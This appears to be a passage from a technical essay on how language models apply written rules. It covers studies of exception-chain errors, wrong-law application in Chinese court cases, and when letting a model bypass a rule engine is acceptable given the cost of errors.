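The least explicit design puts the rules in the prompt and leaves the model to apply them. Handschuh and colleagues call this "Prose Policy" when nothing else enforces the rules, since nobody can tell which sentence in the prompt an answer followed.

Reading errors occur even when the model can't have learned a rival version of the rule. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, invented a law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant therefore meets this part of the law if

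A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but qualifies through D. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, GPT-5-mini in two of three, and GPT-5.4 in none. Simpson and colleagues identify two kinds of error. In "exemption anchoring", the model gives too little weight to the other routes after finding that the applicant fails the main requirement. In "exception chain collapse", it fails to track which exception cancels which.

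In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 test cases right, Opus 61 and GPT-5-mini 51. GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model, got 22 right on an easier set of 48. The team repeated each of Opus's seven failed cases ten times, and Opus was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

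By April, Opus got 67 cases right under the same model name, so the strongest models can now apply many such chains. Small models probably can't be trusted to, since the cheaper ones did much worse. The study is weaker evidence for the authors' own rule engine, which their company, Aethis, is deploying, because the engine's 100% score was measured against an answer key that came from the same coded rules it runs. This resembles the catalogue's "Circular Evaluation". The engine's results on LegalBench, a public set of legal questions made by others, are more convincing. On 949 cases from nine of its tasks, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models.

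When the model knows a rival rule, common practice is another source of error. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, using Chinese court judgments from after the new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Courts generally apply the law in force when the events took place, so many of these cases still fell under the old law. The models scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did.

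Missing knowledge wasn't the main cause of the errors on old-law cases, since the same models scored at least 88% when asked which law a provision came from. A short hint about how laws apply over time raised scores on these cases from 9% to 28% for an 8-billion-parameter legal model and from 20% to 47% for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, but both still did far worse than on new-law cases. Similarly, if a clinic puts its vaccine rule in the prompt, the model may still default to the usual age.

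### When bypass does no harm

One can argue that bypassing the rules is harmless when only correctness matters. A correct dose is equally safe whether it came from the model's weights or from rule 12, and forcing the model to use the rules takes time and can introduce errors.

Some results support this. In the artificial interviews with up to 48 questions, a reasoning model with the rules in its prompt was right in at least 58 of 60 runs, which was not measurably worse than the hybrid. On a simple review of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid, and took a third of the time. Handschuh and colleagues also found that the hybrid's cost advantage in long interviews disappeared once they counted providers' discounts for repeated input.

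Letting the model bypass the rule engine can improve a hybrid system's accuracy. On medical calculations, CPUNeSy with Seed answered only 78% of questions, so its overall accuracy was 72.5%. When the same model answered the remaining questions freely, overall accuracy rose to 90.1%, compared with 76.2% for the model with reference text and no rule engine.

Whether such a fallback is worthwhile depends on the cost of errors. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, report earlier results in which GPT-5 calculated people's tax. Alone, it got 76% of cases right and 24% wrong. When it translated each case for a program with hand-coded tax rules, 50% were right, 2% were wrong and 48% received no answer. If a wrong answer costs W and no answer costs N, the program is better when

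24W > 2W + 48N

which means that a wrong answer must cost more than about 2.2 times as much as no answer. A tax office would probably accept that trade, while a quiz app wouldn't. The result also depends on the model, since OpenAI's o3 got more cases right with the program (68%) than without it (56%).

The argument for tolerating bypass also assumes the rules stay close to what the model learned. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed amounts in the tax rules, in both the text and the code, and concluded that having the model translate for a program held up better than letting it answer directly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws amended after their training, without access to outside sources. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so the model could be right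 by luck.

Bypass is therefore tolerable when the rules match common knowledge, seldom change, and nobody needs to know why the system gave an answer, but never in a simulated pupil. The clinic could let its model explain freely what a flu vaccine does, but the rule engine should determine who pays for it.
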